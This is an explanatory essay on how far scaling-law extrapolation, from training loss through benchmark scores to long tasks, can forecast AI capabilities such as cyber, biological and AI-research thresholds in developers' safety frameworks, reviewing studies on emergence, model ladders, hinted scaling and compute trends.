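# Can scaling-law extrapolation forecast the AI capabilities that matter for safety?

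## What scaling laws predict and what safety decisions need

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to the amount of computation used in training, the amount of training data and the size of the model. The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and date from 2020 and 2022. Developers use them to plan training runs that cost many millions of dollars, because a formula fitted to small, cheap models gives a good estimate of how well a large one will predict text. Safety decisions depend on whether a coming model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers, or do the research that produces its own successor. Companies and governments want to know this early enough to prepare, but researchers disagree about how much of it they can learn from scaling laws.

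### Training loss and the formulas that predict it

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. It predicts each token by assigning a probability to every possible one. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training loss is the average of these penalties, so lower is better. Some writers prefer perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

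In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that the loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For example, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whether the model was small or large. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the trends could not continue forever, because human text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce its loss to zero.

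Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave that limit a place in the formula. They trained more than 400 models and arrived at

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss: the unpredictability of the text itself, which even a perfect predictor would face. The term with N is the extra loss that comes from the model's finite size, and the term with D is the extra loss that comes from finite training.

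Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10^23 operations. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.2. A second tenfold increase would multiply each by the same factor again.

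| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor of 1.69 | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 | 6.9 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 | 6.5 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 | 6.1 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072, the next by 0.051.

Even this relationship, by far the best measured in the subject, has needed correction. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the earlier training set-up, which made short runs look less effective than they could be, and partly to the small size of the earlier models, many with under 100 million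 parameters. Meanwhile, the industry had trained very large models on comparatively little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and Gopher, two flagship models of the time, used one to two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

The fitted constants are also less certain than the general shape of the curve. When Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula above to find the best model size for Gopher's budget, they got 40 billion parameters, well short of the 70 billion they chose for Chinchilla on the same budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data to refit the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculated that if the exponents are near 0.35, a constant ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires the constant above D to be about 2.85 times the constant above N, but the published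 values are almost equal. The table shows the curve's general behavior reasonably well, but its third decimal place is not very reliable.

### What a lower loss leaves open

On its own, a 0.07 drop in loss tells a planner almost nothing about any particular task. The drop looks trivial in terms of perplexity, which falls from 6.9 to 6.5, but large as a share of the loss above the floor, which falls by 29%.

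Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99, about 0.06 above Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%. So a loss difference of this size can matter a good deal, but finding that out required running the test. Even in text prediction, Chinchilla's advantage varied by source. On The Pile, a collection of text from many sources, its error was 16% lower than Gopher's on old books from Project Gutenberg but only 3% lower on biomedical abstracts.

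A model can gain an important ability while its average loss barely changes. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, and that a new model raises the probability it gives to the right answer on those tokens from 1% to 99%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005. A drop of 0.07 in average loss could therefore come from about 150 changes of that kind, or from slightly better guesses everywhere and no such changes.

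Kaplan and colleagues had suspected that the loss would not reveal particular abilities. They compared it to the growth of an economy, whose smooth curve does not show which technologies are behind it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) then collected examples of abilities that improved abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter version. In a family of Google models that wrote short programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. Researchers use the term "emergence" for a sharp rise in a measured ability that could not be foreseen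 from smaller models' scores. Ganguli and colleagues considered such jumps compatible with a smooth loss because an average can be easier to predict than the individual results that make it up, as seasonal averages are easier to predict than tomorrow's weather.

Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, describes a laboratory that trains a larger model as "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but cannot list them in advance. OpenAI had forecast a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1% of its resources. But across the 202 tasks of BIG-Bench, a broad benchmark, Bowman found that some scores climbed steadily with scale, some jumped and some got worse. He also noted that GPT-3 could do better on hard problems if a user asked it to write out its reasoning, which researchers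 discovered only several months after the model was in wide public use. Finding such abilities is a problem of elicitation, the prompting, tools, training and budget that bring out a model's best performance, and curves of loss against compute contain no information about it.

Researchers have since tried to close part of the gap by predicting test scores from a predicted loss. The larger question came back in November 2026, with policy attached. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls the measure "our closest approximation of model IQ", to be used alongside other evaluations. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity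 fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, with skills in mathematics and cybersecurity appearing along the way. (OpenAI measured this on its own dataset, so the figures do not compare with Hoffmann's.)

Pachocki himself listed the weaknesses of perplexity, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also misses gains from outside pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. The most important of these gains comes from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. This greatly improves what the model can do but does not change its perplexity.

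That omission looks large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concluded that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the effect for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models.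 If it does, a forecaster who knew the future loss exactly would still miss about half of the progress.

### What a safety forecast has to deliver

A useful safety forecast names a capability, gives a date or range of dates for it, and comes early enough to act on.

Developers have already written down many of the capabilities that worry them as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* pairs such thresholds with the mitigations they require. Anthropic describes this approach as an if-then commitment about risks that do not exist at the time of writing but could emerge quickly. Its example from biology is "biological science capabilities that could assist" in the creation of weapons. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's Critical level, the higher of two, as a model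 that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". For AI research, Anthropic sets its threshold at AI "doubling the rate of progress", and in April 2026 it revised the text to define this more clearly. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a fivefold acceleration that lasts for several months.

All of these describe effects in the world rather than benchmark scores. That is sensible, since people fear the weapon or the break-in itself, but effects are hard to measure. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI never defines the "generational improvement" whose pace it promises to watch, and that the threshold would be triggered only after about three years' worth of progress had accumulated. The essay proposes halting when a model's 50% time horizon passes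 two months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements. An outside body could check such a rule, but the rule works only if a model that completes two-month test tasks is in fact close to transforming AI research, which is also hard to establish.

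The warning time a developer needs depends on what the threshold triggers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High capability level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical level must have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Testing a finished model is enough to comply with the High requirement, but it comes late for Critical, because the dangerous model already exists inside the company by then.

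In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model GPT-6 Astra, a conclusion it said it had reached "last night". By 1 September it had placed Astra at the Critical level. In the weeks between, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was rewriting its safety framework and adding monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20%. Such changes are hard to design, test and pay for overnight. Even a rough forecast some months ahead would have been more useful than a precise measurement on the day. The need for time to prepare also favours a safety margin below any threshold.

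### From computation to effects in the world

To get from a training budget to one of these thresholds, a forecaster has to make four inferences, each based on the one before.

| Inference | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| From compute to loss | Larger models stay on the curve fitted to smaller ones, and suitable data does not run out |
| From loss to benchmark scores | Models with equal loss score about equally, whatever their post-training |
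| From benchmark scores to long tasks | Skill on short, well-specified questions carries over to hours or weeks of dependent steps |
| From long tasks to effects in the world | Finishing the task removes the real obstacle, such as laboratory work, a defended network or a shortage of computers for experiments |

Only the inference from compute to loss has a formula as well established as Hoffmann's. Even there, predicting a date is harder than predicting a loss, because the forecaster has to work backwards from a given loss to the compute needed to reach it. As the curve flattens, a small error in the loss shifts the date more. An error of 0.01 corresponds to about 38% more compute between the first two rows of the earlier table, and about 57% more between the second and third.

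The next inference can magnify the error again. If an ability rises as steeply as three-digit addition did in GPT-3, a modest mistake about the model's position on the curve is enough to confuse a system that nearly always fails with one that usually succeeds.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four inferences typically misjudges the compute needed for the capability by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is a factor of four. If they all point the same way, the total is a factor of sixteen. If the compute behind leading models grew fourfold a year, the forecast date would be off by one year in the first case and two in the second. The second case is plausible because a new post-training method can both raise benchmark scores at a given loss and help models keep going on long tasks. A forecaster who relied on older models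 would then underestimate progress at both steps.

A forecaster can skip some of the steps by extrapolating benchmark scores or task lengths directly against time. The forecaster then doesn't need to know the loss, but has to assume that whatever mixture of compute, data and new methods produced the past trend will keep arriving at the same pace.

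## From training loss to test scores

Suppose a developer has a good forecast of its next model's training loss and wants to know how the model will score on a particular test. The usual method is to predict a loss specific to the test, then convert that loss into a percentage of right answers.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates task loss, the loss on a specific test, with an item from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short scene. A woman is outdoors with a bucket and a dog that wants to avoid its bath. In the right continuation, she wets the dog and it runs off. The researchers give the model the scene followed by this answer, and record the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer's text, divided by the answer's length. The task loss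 is the average over all the questions. It can be measured even for a small model that always picks the wrong continuation, and it falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the right one.

To predict the task loss, Bhagia and colleagues reuse the form of Hoffmann's formula for training loss and fit new constants for each benchmark. To turn the task loss into accuracy, they fit an S-shaped curve:

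accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets the steepness (it is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls). The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in between, so the same error in the loss can change the predicted score a lot or hardly at all. For example, if guessing gives 25%, the ceiling is 100% and k is −10, an error of 0.05 in the loss moves the forecast by about nine points in the middle of the rise, but by less than half a point for a weak model whose loss is 0.5 above the midpoint.

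### GPT-4, Llama 3 and the model ladders

The best-known early forecast predicted test results directly from compute, without using the training loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. For its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and extrapolated it to GPT-4 across a thousandfold gap in compute. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is easier to extrapolate than the pass rate but measures something different. If a model solves one problem 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 10%. OpenAI also noted that larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems even though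 the overall trend was smooth.

Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024. It related compute to the loss on the correct answers of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and then used an S-shaped curve to relate that loss to accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues saw drawbacks in covering only one benchmark and in having to find the best model size for each compute budget first.

Their own "model ladder" avoids that search. They trained 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They then forecast the scores of two larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same data mix. The whole ladder used 3.2% of the smaller target's compute and 1.3% of the larger one's. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the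 ladder.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the errors were as follows, each as a percentage of the true value.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted task loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error with both steps chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
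| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The errors of the two steps added up on ARC-Challenge but partly cancelled on Social IQa, so a good final forecast doesn't prove that both steps were good. The forecasts for both targets were within two points on PIQA, MMLU, HellaSwag and Social IQa, and the average absolute error over all eight benchmarks was about four points.

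That is impressive for so little compute, but the researchers chose benchmarks that suited the method, leaving out BoolQ and Winogrande because the small models' results on them were too noisy. Forecasting errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated more across its last ten saved versions, with a correlation of 0.82. Forecasters can measure this fluctuation before anyone trains the big model, to identify the benchmarks they are likely to forecast poorly.

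Bhagia and colleagues also chose a convenient question format. They computed the loss on the text of each option and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice, whereas most tests show a model all the options and ask for a letter. Small models do better than chance when scored by loss, but models can answer with the right letter only at several billion parameters. The ladder was therefore of little use for predicting scores in the letter format, even though the questions were the same.

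### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The jump in scores on the letter format is a mild case of emergence, which Jason Wei and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2022. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, developers will get no warning of them from testing small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that a jump can come from how researchers measure performance. One cause is a test with too few questions. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times out of ten, so the test will usually miss any improvement from one in a million. The other is a metric that gives no credit for partial success.

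If an answer needs 50 correct steps and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time produces a correct answer only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 98% accuracy per step, the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 61%. When only final answers are scored, steady improvement per step therefore looks like a change from being unable to do the task to usually succeeding.

Taking logarithms removes most of the jump. The negative logarithm of the success rate is 50 times that of the per-step accuracy, so it falls from 5.3 to 1.0 to 0.5, roughly in proportion to the per-step error rate. This may be why OpenAI predicted the logarithm of the pass rate more successfully than it could have expected to predict the pass rate itself.

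For safety, however, the all-or-nothing success rate is often the one that matters. An intruder who gets 45 of 50 steps right has usually not broken into the network. A forecaster can predict per-step accuracy, which changes smoothly, and convert it to a success rate, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast is 98% per step and the true figure is 99%, the one-point error becomes an error of about 24 points in the success rate over 50 steps.

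The conversion also requires someone to list the steps and score them separately, which is easy for long addition and much harder for an attack that nobody has carried out. The steps of real work are also not independent. A model that notices and fixes its own mistakes will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and a forecaster cannot work out how much more often from the model's per-step accuracy.

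Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues described certain tasks as "stubbornly emergent", and in 2024, Du and colleagues argued that accuracy becomes predictable only after the training loss drops below a threshold. So Schaeffer's 2023 argument explains only some of the jumps. Either way, zero scores from small models are not evidence that a larger one will also score zero.

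### Why the wrong answers matter

Schaeffer later found that a smoother metric is not always enough. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and tracked the score on each question through every step from the model's raw output to a mark of right or wrong.

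The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC-Challenge, this number tracked training compute closely, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together). Converting the logarithm back into an ordinary probability doesn't change how the models rank.

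The scorer then keeps only the probabilities of the answer choices and rescales them to add up to 1. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Finally, the scorer records a 1 if the most probable choice is correct and a 0 if it isn't, which weakens the correlation further.

The rescaling makes test scores harder to predict because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. The model is right if it spreads the remaining 60% evenly over the other three, giving each 20%, but wrong if it puts the whole 60% on one tempting mistake.

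A better model can therefore score lower on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a small model spreads its probability over many possible continuations, giving the correct option 0.001 and each wrong one 0.0005. It gets the question right because the correct option is the most probable of those listed. A larger model puts more probability on plausible answers, giving 0.10 to the correct option but 0.15 to a popular misconception. Loss on the correct answer falls from 6.9 to 2.3, but accuracy on the question drops from 1 to 0.

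Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such effects do not cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another does not change accuracy unless one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. They also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on how close the model's probabilities are to the truth. It was smoother than accuracy, but it also depends on the wrong options, and it did not restore the lost correlation.

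They propose forecasting the probability of each wrong answer as well. They found some evidence that this could work, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. Bhagia and colleagues had tried a task loss that takes the wrong options into account, and it made their forecasts worse on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag.

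The ladder forecast MMLU to within 1.3% without taking the wrong answers into account, which suggests that their effect can be quite regular when a benchmark is large and all the models share the same training data. Results on single questions remain hard to predict, which should worry anyone concerned about one particular dangerous task. However, such tasks are rarely multiple-choice, and Schaeffer's result applies directly only to multiple-choice tasks.

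### How often the forecasts work

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common predictable improvement is. They reanalyzed a 2024 study in which Gadre and colleagues trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. For 18 of those tasks (39%), Lourie and colleagues found that accuracy followed a nearly straight line once they applied a simple transformation to the loss.

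The other 28 failed in different ways. On some tasks, models got worse as their loss improved, or got better and then worse. On others, the results were too noisy to show a trend, or there was no trend. On "breakthrough" tasks, accuracy stayed flat and then rose sharply.

Small changes in the set-up could alter the result. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure all their losses on some common text, and there is no obvious choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. With the same models and test scores but loss measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to score much higher at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the same switch reversed which collection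 looked better.

The same task could also show different trends in two studies. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues (2025) on ten tasks that both had used, and the trends differed on three. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA went up and down in Gadre's data but rose steadily in Magnusson's. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options, and the models were also different. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's data but none in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

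The 39% figure probably underestimates what a careful forecaster could achieve. Breakthrough tasks count as failures because a straight line cannot extrapolate them, although an S-shaped curve sometimes can. The BoolQ result shows that a trend may seem absent only because data are missing. Gadre and colleagues themselves aimed to predict an average over many tasks, since averages are steadier than individual scores. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques might improve forecasts and that their evidence comes from only two projects. Still, a safety team can't assume that the one capability it cares about will be predictable.

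### Replies and later work

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, disputed the claim of unreliability and recommended dropping the intermediate loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a direct relationship between accuracy Q and training compute C:

−log Q = A / C^α

The formula can produce something that looks very much like emergence. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. Accuracy could then rise from 0.2% to 4%, 20%, 45% and 67% over four tenfold increases. Accuracy on the 50-step answer behaves in nearly the same way if the error rate per step falls as a power law. Krajewski and colleagues, however, offer no theory of why their formula works.

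They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about 2 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In a direct comparison, the formula's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

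This seems to contradict Bhagia and colleagues, who also predicted accuracy in a single step and were off by more than 30 points on average. But the two groups used different formulas, and the ladder's targets were 80 to 200 times beyond its largest model, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better for long extrapolations. A factor of 6.7 is only 16 months of growth if the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier illustration.

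Apple's results also come with conditions. The researchers kept the ratio of tokens to parameters and the mix of data fixed, and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance. When they trained models on general web text alone, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Adding compute to the same recipe would have produced a good curve for general knowledge without showing what models trained on a different mix of data could do.

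*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the usual two-step method: that the average loss contains everything needed to predict every task, and that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the loss falls. It drops both and uses a neural network to predict test scores from the loss on each token and the model's earlier scores.

The first of these assumptions fails badly when the models come from different developers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy et al., 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text and compared the ranking with their scores on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The average rank correlation was only 0.36. The paper then measured each model's predictions on worked solutions, including how often the next word was among the model's top guesses. Combinations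 of such measurements raised the correlation to 0.81. They also roughly halved the error in forecasts of a model's later accuracy from early in its training, over an 18-fold range of compute.

Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, build on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have about equal abilities if they learned from the same data, even if their size or architecture differs. Lourie and colleagues also suggest that forecasts from very small models have such a poor record because these models are extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Trying only 4 combinations of settings at each size revealed no scaling law, even for the loss, while trying 256 revealed an accurate one. But they warn that small errors still compound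 when researchers extrapolate the loss.

A developer scaling up a fixed recipe is therefore in a much better position to predict test scores from loss than an outsider comparing different companies' models. But developers change the recipe's data between model generations, and post-training then changes abilities that the pretraining loss didn't measure.

### Forecasting when small models score zero

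Forecasting is hardest when every affordable model fails the test, because an S-shaped curve fitted to scores near zero can rise almost anywhere. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted the usual curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. They got a forecast of nearly 100% for the largest model, which actually scored 12%.

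They address this by making the test easier by degrees. They can show the model the first part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words hidden, or mix its next-word predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger, even for models that fail without them, and a stronger hint has much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers fit one surface to accuracy as a function of both scale and hints, then use it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no hints. Others have looked for an early signal by fine-tuning small models on the task.

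The best test used Delphi, a family of models trained on a single recipe at a range of compute budgets. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the teacher method and models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while the standard curve, fitted to the same models, gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests in the study, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

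This is the strongest evidence so far that a forecaster can predict later scores from models that all score zero, but the method needs careful preparation. The Delphi forecasts relied on several training runs at most budgets, and with only one run at each, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The simpler hints were less useful for the weakest models, since Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored at most 12% even when the hint was the whole solution. Delphi was also the only one of the five model families designed for this kind of study.

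The tests were mathematics and exam questions with known solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending the idea to longer tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. A safety team could do that for a cyberattack that experts have already carried out in a test network, but not for a weapon nobody has built or a research result nobody has found, because there is no successful attempt to replay.

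## Training compute, capability scores and dates as predictors

People outside a lab seldom know the loss of its next model, but they can often estimate its training compute. Until 2024, compute was a good guide to how one model would compare with another. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve benchmarks into a single general capability score for each model in *Safetywashing*. Among base models, which have had no post-training, ranking by compute gave nearly the same order as ranking by this score, with a correlation of 0.965.

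Training compute became a weaker predictor of capability when the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Forecasters who can't rely on compute can extrapolate from models' scores on many tests or from their release dates. Both approaches have had successes, but they rest on assumptions that matter a great deal for dangerous capabilities.

### What training compute leaves out

OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before. Keeping to that pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the ECI, concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which was released about five months earlier. Epoch is unsure of the exact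 amounts but considers the ordering very likely. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new techniques, they could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an older model that needed $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is rough, because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

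Some pairs of models in Epoch AI's table of ECI scores isolate the effect better. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by post-training the base model of DeepSeek-V3. V3 scores 133.1, and R1, released less than four weeks later, scores 139.7. The best non-reasoning models took about a year to improve that much. Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the "thinking" version scores 5.7 points higher than the ordinary one.

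Part of the advantage comes from inference compute, the computation spent when a trained model works on a task. Reasoning models write long intermediate notes before answering, so some of their gain requires extra computation on every question. OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more computation on each answer. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the Pro version scores 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points above the standard one. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but gains of that size would equal six to eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Tools such as a search engine or a place to run code can raise scores further, also without adding to training compute.

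More pretraining still improved models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released over eight months, presumably with little change in method. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored as well as the trend implied or slightly better. The scaling law still held for a fixed training method, but other methods had come to need less compute for the same improvement.

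In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains in AI capability had come largely without larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since January. Epoch's figures fit this account. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year.

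The definition of training compute has also become less clear. When a developer trains a small model on text written by a large one, the small model's total might or might not include the compute that produced the large one. A total that counts only the final training run also leaves out experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of media reports. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute could therefore miss a very capable model.

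### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

A forecaster could try to fix the method by adding post-training compute as a second input. Post-training compute started low and grew fast, by as much as tenfold every four months according to one estimate that Epoch cites. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute after eight months. Keeping up the pace after that would require multiplying total training compute, so Epoch expected it to last little more than a year.

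In 2025, Khatri and colleagues produced one of the first large studies of how reinforcement learning scales. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased. With a stable training recipe, they could extrapolate from smaller runs, and they correctly predicted the course of a single 100,000 GPU-hour run. Many design choices affected only how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, but others changed the ceiling.

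The ceiling makes these curves quite different from Hoffmann's formula for pretraining loss. A forecaster who sees only the early part of a run may struggle to tell a recipe that will level off at 60% from one that will level off at 80%. The curves also describe performance on held-out problems of the kind used in training, so they don't show how much a model trained on mathematics will improve at finding security flaws. No formula yet covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute together across different developers' recipes.

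### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of its rate range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

At the low end, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Pretraining loss leaves out most of what post-training adds. At the high end, Aaron Scher estimated in 2025 how quickly new models trained with less compute match the benchmark scores of older models trained with more.

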